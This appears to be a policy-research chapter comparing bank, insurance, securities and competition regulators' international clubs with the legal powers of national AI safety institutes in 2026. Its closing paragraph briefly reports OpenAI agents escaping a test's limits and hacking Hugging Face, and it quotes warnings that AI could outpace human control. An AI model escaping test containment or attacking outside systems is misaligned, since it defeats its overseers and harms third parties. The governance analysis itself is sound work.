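American caution delayed the adoption of Basel II. The United States had been a leading promoter of the standard, but it published its final rule only in December 2007 and required only the largest banks to follow it. Eight of them received permission to use their own models in February 2014, nearly ten years after the Committee had finished the standard. In *US Implementation of Basel II*, Verdier argued that a thorough domestic process makes regulators more accountable to legislators and local interests, but causes delay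 and puts the uniformity of the standard at risk. This trade-off is hard to avoid with soft law, because the freedom to adapt a rule at home helps governments agree in Basel but also lets them change what they agreed.

### Basel III in December 2026

The Committee finished the last part of Basel III in December 2017 and wanted members to apply it from January 2022, but postponed the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The three largest Western jurisdictions all missed the new date.

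| Jurisdiction | Start of the 2017 reforms | Main delays |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | January 2025 for most rules | Two postponements of the trading rules, to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 for most rules | Postponed from January 2025 and then January 2026 |
| United States | No date yet | Replaced its 2023 proposal in March 2026 |

On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote before the end of the year (Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*). That vote would settle the rule's text but not necessarily its start date, because the March proposal had no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). Banking and housing groups asked for a start no earlier than 2028 (Wolak (2026), in *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*).

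The rules have also become much milder. The 2023 proposal would have raised core capital requirements by an estimated 16 per cent at the affected banks, and a revised 2024 plan would have raised them by 9 per cent at the largest ones, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026) reported that the March 2026 version would lower requirements by about 5 per cent. These figures cover different groups of banks, so they are only roughly comparable.

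Opinions differ on whether this is a retreat. *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, welcomed the change. Supporters of higher requirements can reply that banks lobbied hard against the 2023 plan and got most of what they wanted. Trump's pressure on the Fed cannot fully explain the change, because the first large reduction came in 2024, before he returned to office.

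### Market power as a sixth condition

The five usual conditions leave out market power, which appears in nearly every stage of this history. Foreign banks could not easily do without access to New York and London, and the authorities there could refuse them entry. A fair test for market power would be whether a club's members control markets that outside firms cannot do without, and whether they can legally close those markets to a firm that does not meet the standard.

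The change in the negotiations after January 1987 is the strongest evidence that the threat of exclusion mattered. Congress made the threat more formal in 1991, after the BCCI scandal, by requiring the Fed to check that a foreign bank had proper consolidated supervision at home before letting it open an American office. The Committee's 1992 minimum standards encouraged every host country to do something similar. Ho's result on market forces also suggests that the threat mattered, though he was measuring reputation with investors as much as fear of exclusion.

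Recent delays also test whether other countries follow the largest market. If they do, they should hesitate when it stops. In January 2025 the British authorities postponed their rules by a year, saying they wanted more clarity about American plans. The European Commission delayed its trading rules, citing competition with foreign banks. Both had the legal powers, expert staff and common formula they needed to go ahead. But the European Union applied most of the package without waiting for the United States, so American hesitation slows others more than it stops them.

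Market power also appears to have limits. The Concordat and consolidation began as the work of European experts, with no comparable threat behind them. Chey's cases and the reasons Jones describes suggest that many countries adopted the rules for prestige or to please advisers, even when few of their banks had any prospect of opening in New York. And a government that adopts a rule to gain its banks access to foreign markets may comply only as far as foreign authorities can check.

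Market power therefore looks close to necessary for the founding members to agree on a costly common standard. It seems to help the standard spread, though other influences can replace it, and to do little to guarantee real compliance. A large market gives a supervisor leverage only if the law lets someone exclude a firm from it. An AI institute gets little leverage from the size of its country's market if it can neither keep a model off that market nor persuade another authority to do so.

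## 1994 to 2026: regulator clubs that lacked one of the conditions

By the late 1990s most members of the Basel Committee had some version of all five conditions, so we cannot tell from the Committee's history alone which conditions it could have done without. Other regulators have formed similar clubs without a treaty, and three of these clearly lacked one of the conditions when they started. Insurance supervisors had no common capital measure for 30 years. Many securities regulators could not legally obtain records for a foreign colleague and send them abroad. Competition authorities have strong powers at home but have never agreed on a common numerical standard.

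### Insurance supervisors before they had a measure

National supervisors founded the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) in 1994. Its secretariat is in Basel, and it writes standards for more than 200 jurisdictions, which account for 97 per cent of the world's insurance premiums. These figures come from *State Leadership at the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS)* (2026), by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators coordinate their work.

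For most of its history, the IAIS agreed on principles and let its members set their own numerical requirements. Its Insurance Core Principles describe what a supervisor should be able to do, and assessors check how far a country observes them. The IAIS's *Newsletter* (2026) reports that assessors found Costa Rica's authorities observed or largely observed half of the principles, including those on supervision and corrective action. Such a review can find weak laws or missing powers, but it does not measure whether a particular insurer can pay its claims.

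Insurance supervisors found it harder than bank supervisors to agree on a common measure because an insurer's debts are difficult to value. A bank knows how much its customers have deposited, but an insurer's debts are mostly promises to pay policyholders, sometimes decades later, and their present value depends on the interest rate used to calculate it. A payment of 100 due in 30 years is worth about 55 today at 2 per cent and about 31 at 4 per cent. National rules for choosing the rate differed, so two supervisors could look at the same insurer and disagree about whether it had any capital left.

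### The Insurance Capital Standard

Supervisors became more interested in a common capital standard after 2008, when the American insurer AIG needed a government rescue. Developing one took about a decade and included four consultations, six rounds of trials with insurers' data and five years of monitoring. The IAIS (2024) announced that its members had adopted the Insurance Capital Standard (ICS) in Cape Town on 5 December 2024.

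The ICS applies to large groups that sell insurance in at least three jurisdictions and collect at least a tenth of their premiums outside their home country. A group counts as large if it has at least $50 billion in assets or $10 billion in annual premiums. Supervisors identified 59 such groups, based in 18 jurisdictions. If a group's capital falls below the required amount, its supervisor is supposed to intervene.

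To find the required amount, an insurer calculates separate charges for its insurance, market, credit and operational risks. It then combines them using correlations, because large losses of every kind are unlikely to come at once. For two charges, a and b, with a correlation of r between them, the combined charge is:

√(a² + b² + 2rab)

If the capital charges for two risks are 30 and 40 and their correlation is 0.25, the insurer needs about 56 of capital, not the sum of 70. The 1988 Basel formula added up the weighted assets without allowing for correlation.

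### The American alternative

American regulators opposed the ICS, arguing that it would hurt American companies that sell life insurance and annuities, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Makes Peace With International Insurance Capital Standards Group* (2024). They promoted their own Aggregation Method, which starts from the capital each company in a group must hold under its own country's rules. It multiplies each requirement by a factor called a scalar, to allow for differences between national rules, and adds up the results, as the IAIS's *FAQ on ICS and AM comparability assessment* (2024) explains.

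In August 2025, a working group of state regulators chose a way to set the scalars, described in the papers of the NAIC's *Aggregation Method Implementation (G) Working Group* (2026). It gives insurers in every country the same average capital ratio while leaving each company's surplus capital unchanged. This comes down to:

scalar = (average ratio abroad − 1) ÷ (average ratio in the United States − 1)

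If foreign insurers hold on average twice the capital that their rules require, and American insurers hold three times, the scalar is 0.5. A foreign subsidiary with capital of 20 and a requirement of 10 then counts as having capital of 15 and a requirement of 5. Its surplus is still 10, but its ratio of capital to requirement rises from 200 to 300 per cent.

The calculation treats the average insurer as equally sound in both countries. That is reasonable if foreign insurers have lower ratios because their rules are stricter, but if the insurers are weaker, the scalar hides the weakness.

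The IAIS spent seven years deciding what to do about the American method. In November 2017 its members acknowledged that the United States was developing one, and two years later they agreed to test whether it produced outcomes comparable to those of the ICS. They defined "comparable outcomes" in 2021 and set the detailed criteria in 2023. In November 2024 the IAIS (2024) concluded that the American method "provides a basis" for comparable outcomes, but that the United States still had to work on how the method treated interest rate risk and when supervisors would intervene.

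The verdict was generous, since it rested partly on promises. The version the IAIS tested did not scale the national requirements, and the Americans had not yet written the final version. But the United States was in a strong position to insist, because its state regulators supervise insurers that collect about 45 per cent of the world's premiums.

*Even Giants Need a Club* (Bach and Newman 2005) accepts that a large market gives a country influence over international rules but argues that the country also needs domestic institutions able to use that influence. The insurance dispute fits this argument fairly well. American regulators had a large enough market to avoid a standard they disliked but did not get their own method adopted as the world's standard.

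### Implementation since 2024

Shigeru Ariizumi, who chaired the IAIS executive committee when members adopted the ICS, said a standard "does not mean anything if you don't implement it", according to Moonstone's *Global Insurance Capital Standard gets the nod*. By August 2026 there was little implementation to judge. Members taking part in a first self-assessment had recently completed their questionnaires, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *International Insurance Relations (G) Committee* (2026). The IAIS plans to start detailed assessments in 2027, but only in jurisdictions that agree to them, and has scheduled a three-day assessor course for the start of December.

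The same NAIC committee approved recommendations for carrying out the ICS in the United States on 13 August and passed them to another committee to work out the details. The final Aggregation Method was still a working draft. In June, after comments questioned it, the working group had dropped language about the ratios at which its principles for using the group capital figure would apply. The American version may therefore lack the clear threshold for action that made the 8 per cent minimum useful in banking.

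American law keeps the existing group capital calculation confidential, but the IAIS is writing rules on what insurers must disclose to the public. State regulators discussed the conflict in March 2026 without reaching a consensus, according to Mayer Brown's *US NAIC Spring 2026 National Meeting Highlights* (2026). The United States has promised to apply the disclosure rules once the IAIS adopts them.

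The ICS therefore only partly meets the test for a clear metric. It has a published method and a threshold, but an American group's official figure will come from a different calculation, and outsiders may not be able to see that figure.

### A member that is not a supervisor

US members of the IAIS include the NAIC and all 56 of its members, the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Insurance Office, a part of the Treasury that Congress created in 2010. The office monitors the insurance industry, advises the Treasury secretary and represents the federal government at the IAIS. It can demand data and issue subpoenas, but the states supervise insurers, and the office cannot license an insurer or order one to raise capital.

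The office could therefore help to negotiate a capital standard but could not impose one. IAIS standards are soft law, and adopting them in the United States fell mainly to the states. Any deal had to suit state regulators, which probably explains why the United States is implementing the ICS through a method built on existing state rules. The club could function with a member that lacked supervisory powers because other members from the same country had them.

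The arrangement also caused resentment at home. In NAIC's *Eliminate the Federal Insurance Office* (2025), state regulators argued that the office's powers to collect data and issue subpoenas duplicated theirs and undermined their independence. They welcomed the U.S. House of Representatives' *McCarran-Ferguson Restoration Act* (2026), a January bill that would abolish the office but keep a US Insurance Representative at the Treasury. In July, Senator Ted Cruz and three colleagues introduced a separate bill to abolish the office, and the Senate sent that bill to its banking committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5158 (119th)* (2026).

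The Treasury has been acting as though the office will continue. In March 2026 it re-established the office's advisory committee for a two-year term (PolicyRisk, *Treasury Revives Insurance Advisory Panel for Expert Insights*, 2026). In August the NAIC still listed the office as part of the American delegation.

The office is probably the nearest equivalent in finance to an AI safety institute, since it has expertise and a seat in an international body but cannot order firms to change. It is a poor precedent for a club made up mostly of such bodies, because the state supervisors could always order the changes that it could not.

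### Securities regulators and the entry test

An official investigating suspicious share trades often needs records from another country, where the buyer may have used a local broker and bank account. Regulators used to arrange access to such records mostly through agreements between pairs of authorities. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alone signed more than 30. Linking every pair among 129 regulators this way would take 8,256 agreements.

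The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), founded in 1983, instead offered a single agreement, the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002). The memorandum commits each signatory to obtain information for the others and share it. It gives the attacks of September 2001 as one reason for closer cooperation.

A regulator may sign the memorandum only after showing that its country's law lets it comply. It must be able to obtain records of trades and of the bank and brokerage accounts behind them, pass these to a foreign regulator, and protect what it receives in return. Investment Executive's *Regulators strengthen international cooperation to fight illegal securities activities* described the screening as rigorous. IOSCO lists regulators that pass in Appendix A and those that fall short but commit to seeking the missing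 powers in Appendix B.

The screening let a regulator ask its legislature for specific changes. South Korea and Uruguay were on Appendix B because IOSCO had found gaps in their laws. Both changed their legal systems, passed a new assessment and became full signatories, according to A-Team Insight.

The memorandum had only eight signatories in its first year. Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU* reported that the number rose to 26 within a few years and to 129 by the memorandum's twentieth anniversary in 2022. By then regulators had used it to send one another more than 5,500 requests. IOSCO has since added a more demanding agreement, which commits signatories to further kinds of help, according to IOSCO's *EMMoU Frequently Asked Questions*.

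Bank supervisors had begun cooperating before many of the laws were changed to give them legal gateways. IOSCO instead required regulators to have a gateway before signing, but let those without one stay in the organisation while they worked on it. The screening would have had much less effect if IOSCO had excluded those regulators or let everyone sign at the start.

### Did cooperation change the rules?

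A regulator's power to share records is weak evidence of whether countries' trading rules have become more alike. Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, studied this question for rules on insider trading, in which people trade on important information that the public does not have. Using data on 116 countries from 1977 to 2006, they found that cooperation between regulators was statistically associated with convergence in national policy.

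The result supports the view that regulator networks affect domestic rules, but it does not prove that cooperation caused the convergence. A government that wants foreign investment has reasons both to ban insider trading and to send its regulator to international meetings. Bach and Newman noted in *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation* (2014) that researchers knew very little about why countries join such networks. If the countries that join are already the most likely to reform, a network can look more influential than it is.

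A competing study, *The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws* (2010), found that governments were more likely to adopt and enforce insider trading laws when they were competing for investment, and when their electoral system made it easier for voters to punish them for a bad economy. Each influence mattered less where the other was strong. The study did not give networks the main role, but both explanations could be partly right, since competition for capital may make a government want a law and foreign colleagues may help its regulator write one.

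Bach and Newman's data also stop only four years after the memorandum began, so they provide mostly evidence about earlier cooperation and little about the screening.

### Competition authorities without a common number

Competition authorities investigate price-fixing, review mergers and act against firms that abuse a dominant position. Most can fine companies or stop a merger, either themselves or through the courts, so they started with strong powers. Their club, the International Competition Network (ICN), grew from 16 agencies in 2001 to more than 140, according to the ICN (2019).

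It has been most successful with merger procedure. In the late 1990s the number of mergers rose sharply, and so did the number of countries with merger laws (Anderson and Culliford, *Surveying the Surveys*, 2021). These countries had not coordinated their rules on which deals companies had to report, or when and where, so a company planning one international merger could face several sets of forms and deadlines.

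The ICN responded with its *Recommended Practices for Merger Notification & Review Procedures* (2002), which it extended until 2018. They cover 13 subjects, including the length of reviews, confidentiality and the powers an agency needs. One practice advises countries to review only deals that combine previously independent businesses in a lasting way and are likely to change the market materially. This excludes arrangements the companies could easily reverse. Askin's *Merger Review* (2013) called the ICN's recommendations a driving force behind the convergence of merger laws and procedures.

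Verdier's account of regulator networks would predict this success, because simpler procedures save companies money and no authority has to approve a merger it would otherwise have blocked.

Members have converged less on how to judge dominant firms. Their recommended practices cover how to decide whether a firm is dominant, but their guidance on what such a firm may do relies more on a workbook and other analytical aids. At one annual meeting, they adopted new recommended practices on mergers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Competition Network Adopts Recommended Practices on Merger Notification and Review*. On how dominant firms exclude rivals they adopted only a framework for analysis, and on setting fines for price-fixing only a report.

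Many authorities use the same formula to measure how concentrated a market is. They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results. But the score depends on how an authority defines the market. If two brewers split one country's beer sales equally, the score for that country is 5,000. If the relevant market is the whole continent, where they are two of ten equal brewers, the score is 1,000. Authorities also decide for themselves what score should worry them.

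After 25 years, the International Competition Network (ICN) still has no equivalent of Basel's capital ratio. Its members did not need one to agree on procedures, but without one it is hard to tell whether two authorities are equally strict.

### Comparing the three clubs

| Club | What it lacked | Supplied later? | What supplied it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance supervisors (IAIS) | A clear metric | Partly, in 2024 | A decade of drafting and trials after the 2008 crisis, and a compromise with the United States | 30 years |
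| Securities regulators (IOSCO) | Legal gateways in many countries | Yes, for most members | Changes in national law, encouraged by the 2002 screening | 19 years to the memorandum, then 20 more to reach 129 signatories |
| Competition authorities (ICN) | A clear metric | No | Nothing so far | Still missing after 25 years |

A club can last for decades without a common measure, and its members can still agree on principles and procedures, as the early Basel Committee did with the Concordat. The insurance case shows that a large member may refuse to use a common measure even after the others have agreed on one. By contrast, IOSCO could spread legal gateways faster, probably because it could tell a country which powers it lacked and the country could add them by changing its own law. A common capital measure required many countries to give up their preferred methods at once.

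Most members of all three clubs already had some legal power to compel firms in their own countries, and IOSCO's screening extended those powers, so these cases do not show that a club can do without them. They also do not show whether a club needs independence or a shared professional culture, because neither was clearly absent from any of the three.

The comparison also covers only three cases, and they are not fully independent of Basel. The insurance supervisors work from the same city as the Basel Committee, share the Federal Reserve as a member and could learn from the bank capital rules. All three clubs survived, and a club that lacked something essential might have broken up early or never formed, which would keep it out of a comparison like this one.

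## 2023 to 2026: what the AI institutes can legally require

Most authorities in the financial and competition clubs had some legal power over firms at home. Of the Network's ten members, however, only the European Union has a body that can order a frontier developer to hand over information or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. The other institutes test models with developers' permission, though in some countries another part of government has powers that the institute lacks.

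| Member | Demand information | Test without consent | Delay or forbid release | Fine | Powers elsewhere in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Office) | Yes | Yes | Can restrict or withdraw a model, but does not approve it first | Yes | National authorities enforce other parts of the AI Act |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No | No | No law on frontier models |
| United States | No | No | No | No | Federal export controls; laws in three states |
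| South Korea | No | No | No | No | A ministry can investigate, order corrections and impose small fines |
| Japan | No | No | No | No | The government can investigate and advise, without penalties |
| France | No | No | No | No | The AI Office covers French developers |
| Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore | No | No | No | No | No law aimed at frontier models |

### The European Union's AI Office

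The AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb for estimating the number is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 calculations, which is above the threshold. With half as many parameters, the model would fall below the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it on other grounds.

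A developer whose model crosses the line must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. If the AI Office doubts that a developer is complying, it can demand documents. If these do not settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. The Act calls these demands requests, but a developer that refuses one can face a fine. The maximum is:

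the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

For a developer with a turnover of €300 million, 3 per cent is only €9 million, so the maximum is €15 million. For one with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August 2026. The four months since then are too short to show how strictly the AI Office will use its powers. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

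In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus. It mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and would have postponed the rules for them. It would also have put the AI Office in charge of supervising products that a developer builds on its own model. The proposal did not change the August 2026 date for fining model developers.

The AI Office is therefore a supervisor in the banking sense. The one large difference is that developers can release a model in Europe without asking it first, with no equivalent of the licence a bank needs before it opens.

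### The UK institute and the missing bill

The AI Security Institute's website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has since abolished that department. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes technology policy as scattered across government. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had not yet been reassigned. A directorate has no legal powers separate from its ministry's, and no British law lets ministers demand access to a frontier model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that changing this would take legislation.

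In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work in *Guardrails for growth* but concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They listed ten gaps in British rules, including no legal right to test models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. They also proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

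The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the government published the letter the next day. Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript. The institute told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The institute was highly uncertain how far the process would go, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

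Burnham answered with four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies. American supervisors similarly keep examiners permanently at the largest banks, but those examiners have a legal right to be there. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. The one bill it promised covers cyber security for essential services and data centres and would not give the institute a right to test models.

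British ministers have gone back and forth on whether to give the country's AI institute statutory powers. According to ControlAI, a campaign group that wants the institute to become a regulator, the previous prime minister's government had promised to turn it from an advisory body into a statutory one. In September 2026 Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told MPs that he had not ruled out any kind of intervention. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that at the Labour Party conference later that month he was unwilling to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer whom Breese quotes thought he was overstating the law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners rather than a ban.

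On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that Parliament's early factory laws achieved little until 1833, when it appointed four inspectors to enforce them. Britain's AI institute now has more than a hundred technical experts, by Narayan's count, but no law for them to enforce.

The clearest statement against a bill came on 6 December, when Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026).

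### The US centre's agreements

The US centre also depends on developers' consent. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements let the centre evaluate models before and after release and do related research. The Commerce Department, the centre's parent, had also renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to fit President Trump's AI policy.

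These agreements cover most of the leading American developers but do not oblige anyone to act on a bad result. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI policy news site Transformer, explains that neither the companies nor other federal agencies have a legal duty to listen to the centre. No statute sets out its responsibilities either, so an administration could reduce or abolish them without asking Congress.

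Trump's executive order of June 2026 introduced a review period before release, which is also voluntary. An announcement in October covered incident reporting. Neither an order nor an announcement can create a penalty that Congress has not authorised.

### What the rest of the US government has done

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could stop a model anyway. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* said the result was in effect a licensing regime that could later extend to other developers. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

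The US centre had only a small part in this. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the takedown, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But the decision resulted from a contest between senior officials, including the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, and the test results seem to have had little influence on it.

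By July the White House was also deciding which organisations could use certain advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reports that officials called the companies' participation voluntary, but that people familiar with the matter told CNBC it was not. Both descriptions may be partly true, since a company that has just seen a competitor lose two products to an export order has good reason to cooperate without being ordered to.

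However, export controls are a poor basis for a common standard because they are meant to restrict who abroad may receive a technology, not to determine whether it is safe to sell at home. A banking supervisor could tell a bank how far it fell short of a published ratio. Anthropic had no published threshold to meet, so competitors and foreign governments could not learn from its case what a developer must do to keep a model on sale.

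### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A few would connect the US centre's expertise to the government's power.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's present role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, goes further. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and to have a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. One safety group thought the draft did too little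 about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Transformer judged that the limit on state laws left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

A bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic privately circulated its own proposal, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that under this draft, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part after safety advocates criticized it.

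| Proposal | Main new power | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | None, but the centre's role becomes law | US centre |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | License the auditors that large developers must have | US centre |
| Lieu's bill | Shut down a model in an emergency | Department of Homeland Security |
| Anthropic's draft | Block a model after proving imminent catastrophic risk | The government, through a court |

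Only the last two would let anyone stop a model, and neither would give that power to the body that tests models. Anthropic's draft would also require the government to win its case before it could act, whereas the West German banking supervisor could withdraw Herstatt's licence first and leave the bank to contest the decision afterwards. Evaluations seldom prove that a catastrophe is imminent, so the power in Anthropic's draft might be very hard to use. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

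State legislatures have been quicker. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not entitle the state to test a model or block its release, and it gives the US centre no powers.

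### South Korea, Japan, Canada and Singapore

South Korea has the only other national law among the members that places real duties on developers. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to manage the risks of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. The science ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct violations. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Korean institute is part of a government research centre and does not enforce the law.

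Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance. Companies are supposed to cooperate, but the law contains no penalties. The Japanese institute belongs to an agency that promotes information technology. In Canada, a bill that would have regulated high-impact AI systems lapsed in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. The Canadian institute, launched two months earlier, has no power over companies. Singapore's institute is based at a university and works with voluntary frameworks.

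### Whose law reaches the developers

A home authority can put pressure on a developer through its offices, staff and computers, while a host authority can rely only on the developer's wish to do business in its country. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, so most of the Network's members can act only as host authorities. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American.

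The United States is therefore the home authority for most of the developers that the institutes test, and China is the home authority for nearly all the rest. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. But China is not a member of the Network, so nobody represents its government at the meetings.

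The European Union regulates AI developers as a host authority. Its AI Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based, and requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU. The New York and London authorities were in a similar position towards foreign banks in 1987.

Host powers have weaknesses in AI that they did not have in banking. A bank had to open an office or find customers in New York to benefit from the market there, while a developer can gain a great deal from a model it never sells. If it uses the model only for its own research, a law about placing models on the market hardly applies. The MPs counted the lack of controls on internal use among Britain's gaps, and the UK institute has warned about one such use, companies using AI to build AI.

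Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a second weakness. A host authority can order a developer to withdraw such a model, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. In the UK institute's tests of hacking ability, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A standard that bound only closed American models would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by perhaps half a year.

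### Could one or two governments impose a standard?

In January 1987 the United States and Britain had large banks, markets that foreign banks needed and the power to refuse entry. In AI, these advantages are divided among governments. The United States has the developers but no statute that sets a safety standard. The EU has such a statute and a large market but few frontier developers. Britain has the most experienced testers, but it has no such statute, and developers can do without its market.

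In 1987 foreign banks feared losing access to London, whereas Reynolds, a British minister, fears that Britain will lose access to foreign companies' products. He may be exaggerating, since the main American developers still sell in the EU, which has a much stricter law than anything Britain is considering. But leaving a market of 450 million people would cost them much more than leaving one of 70 million, so the European experience is only moderately reassuring for Britain.

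The EU might spread its standard without anyone's agreement. Under what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect, a company that must meet a strict rule in Europe sometimes follows it everywhere, because running two versions of its business costs more. Safety tests could spread this way fairly easily, because a developer that has tested a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the AI Office already has results to show other countries. But restrictions on release are unlikely to spread, because a developer can offer the model later in Europe or not at all. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld a new set of open models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

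Congress could impose a standard on most of the world's frontier developers without foreign consent. American developers would complain about Chinese competitors, much as American banks complained about Japanese ones in the 1980s. That complaint pushed Washington towards an international agreement on capital, and it might do so again. But the threat that worked on Japan would work less well on China, because Japanese banks needed access to New York, whereas Chinese developers have a huge market at home and give many of their models away. The American government could bargain with its control over exports of the advanced chips that Chinese developers want, but so far it has used those controls mainly to slow China down.

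A joint American and European standard would be the closest equivalent to the 1987 deal, and the two could probably enforce it on every developer that sells outside China. The obstacle is political, since Trump has threatened tariffs over European digital rules and the two sides lack the shared purpose that Kapstein saw in American and British bank supervisors. Burnham hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to reach a global agreement, the "Manchester Compact". Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the attempt but argues that it needs both the United States and China. That is a harder condition than the Basel Committee faced, because its founders did not need a rival superpower to take part.

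### Does voluntary access work better than compulsion?

The case for voluntary access rests mostly on the UK institute's record. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Transformer reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses the institute found. Companies may be less willing to share early versions and their engineers' time, and may send everything through their lawyers, if they see testers as inspectors rather than helpful colleagues.

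A second argument concerns timing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* notes that safety standards and the science of AI risk are still at an early stage, so people disagree about whether to create a regulator soon or later. A law that requires a particular test could oblige companies to keep running it long after it stops being informative. This is a good reason to leave the choice of tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to leave out the right of access, which testers will need whichever tests they use.

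Critics can accept the institute's record and still object that it shows only what happens when companies cooperate. Nobody knows what the institute would have found in the models it did not see, or whether companies fixed the problems that were expensive to fix. Governments can also interrupt this cooperation. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to temporarily withhold new models from the institute.

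In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The chair of the science committee then wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan's later reply to the business committee left the question open.

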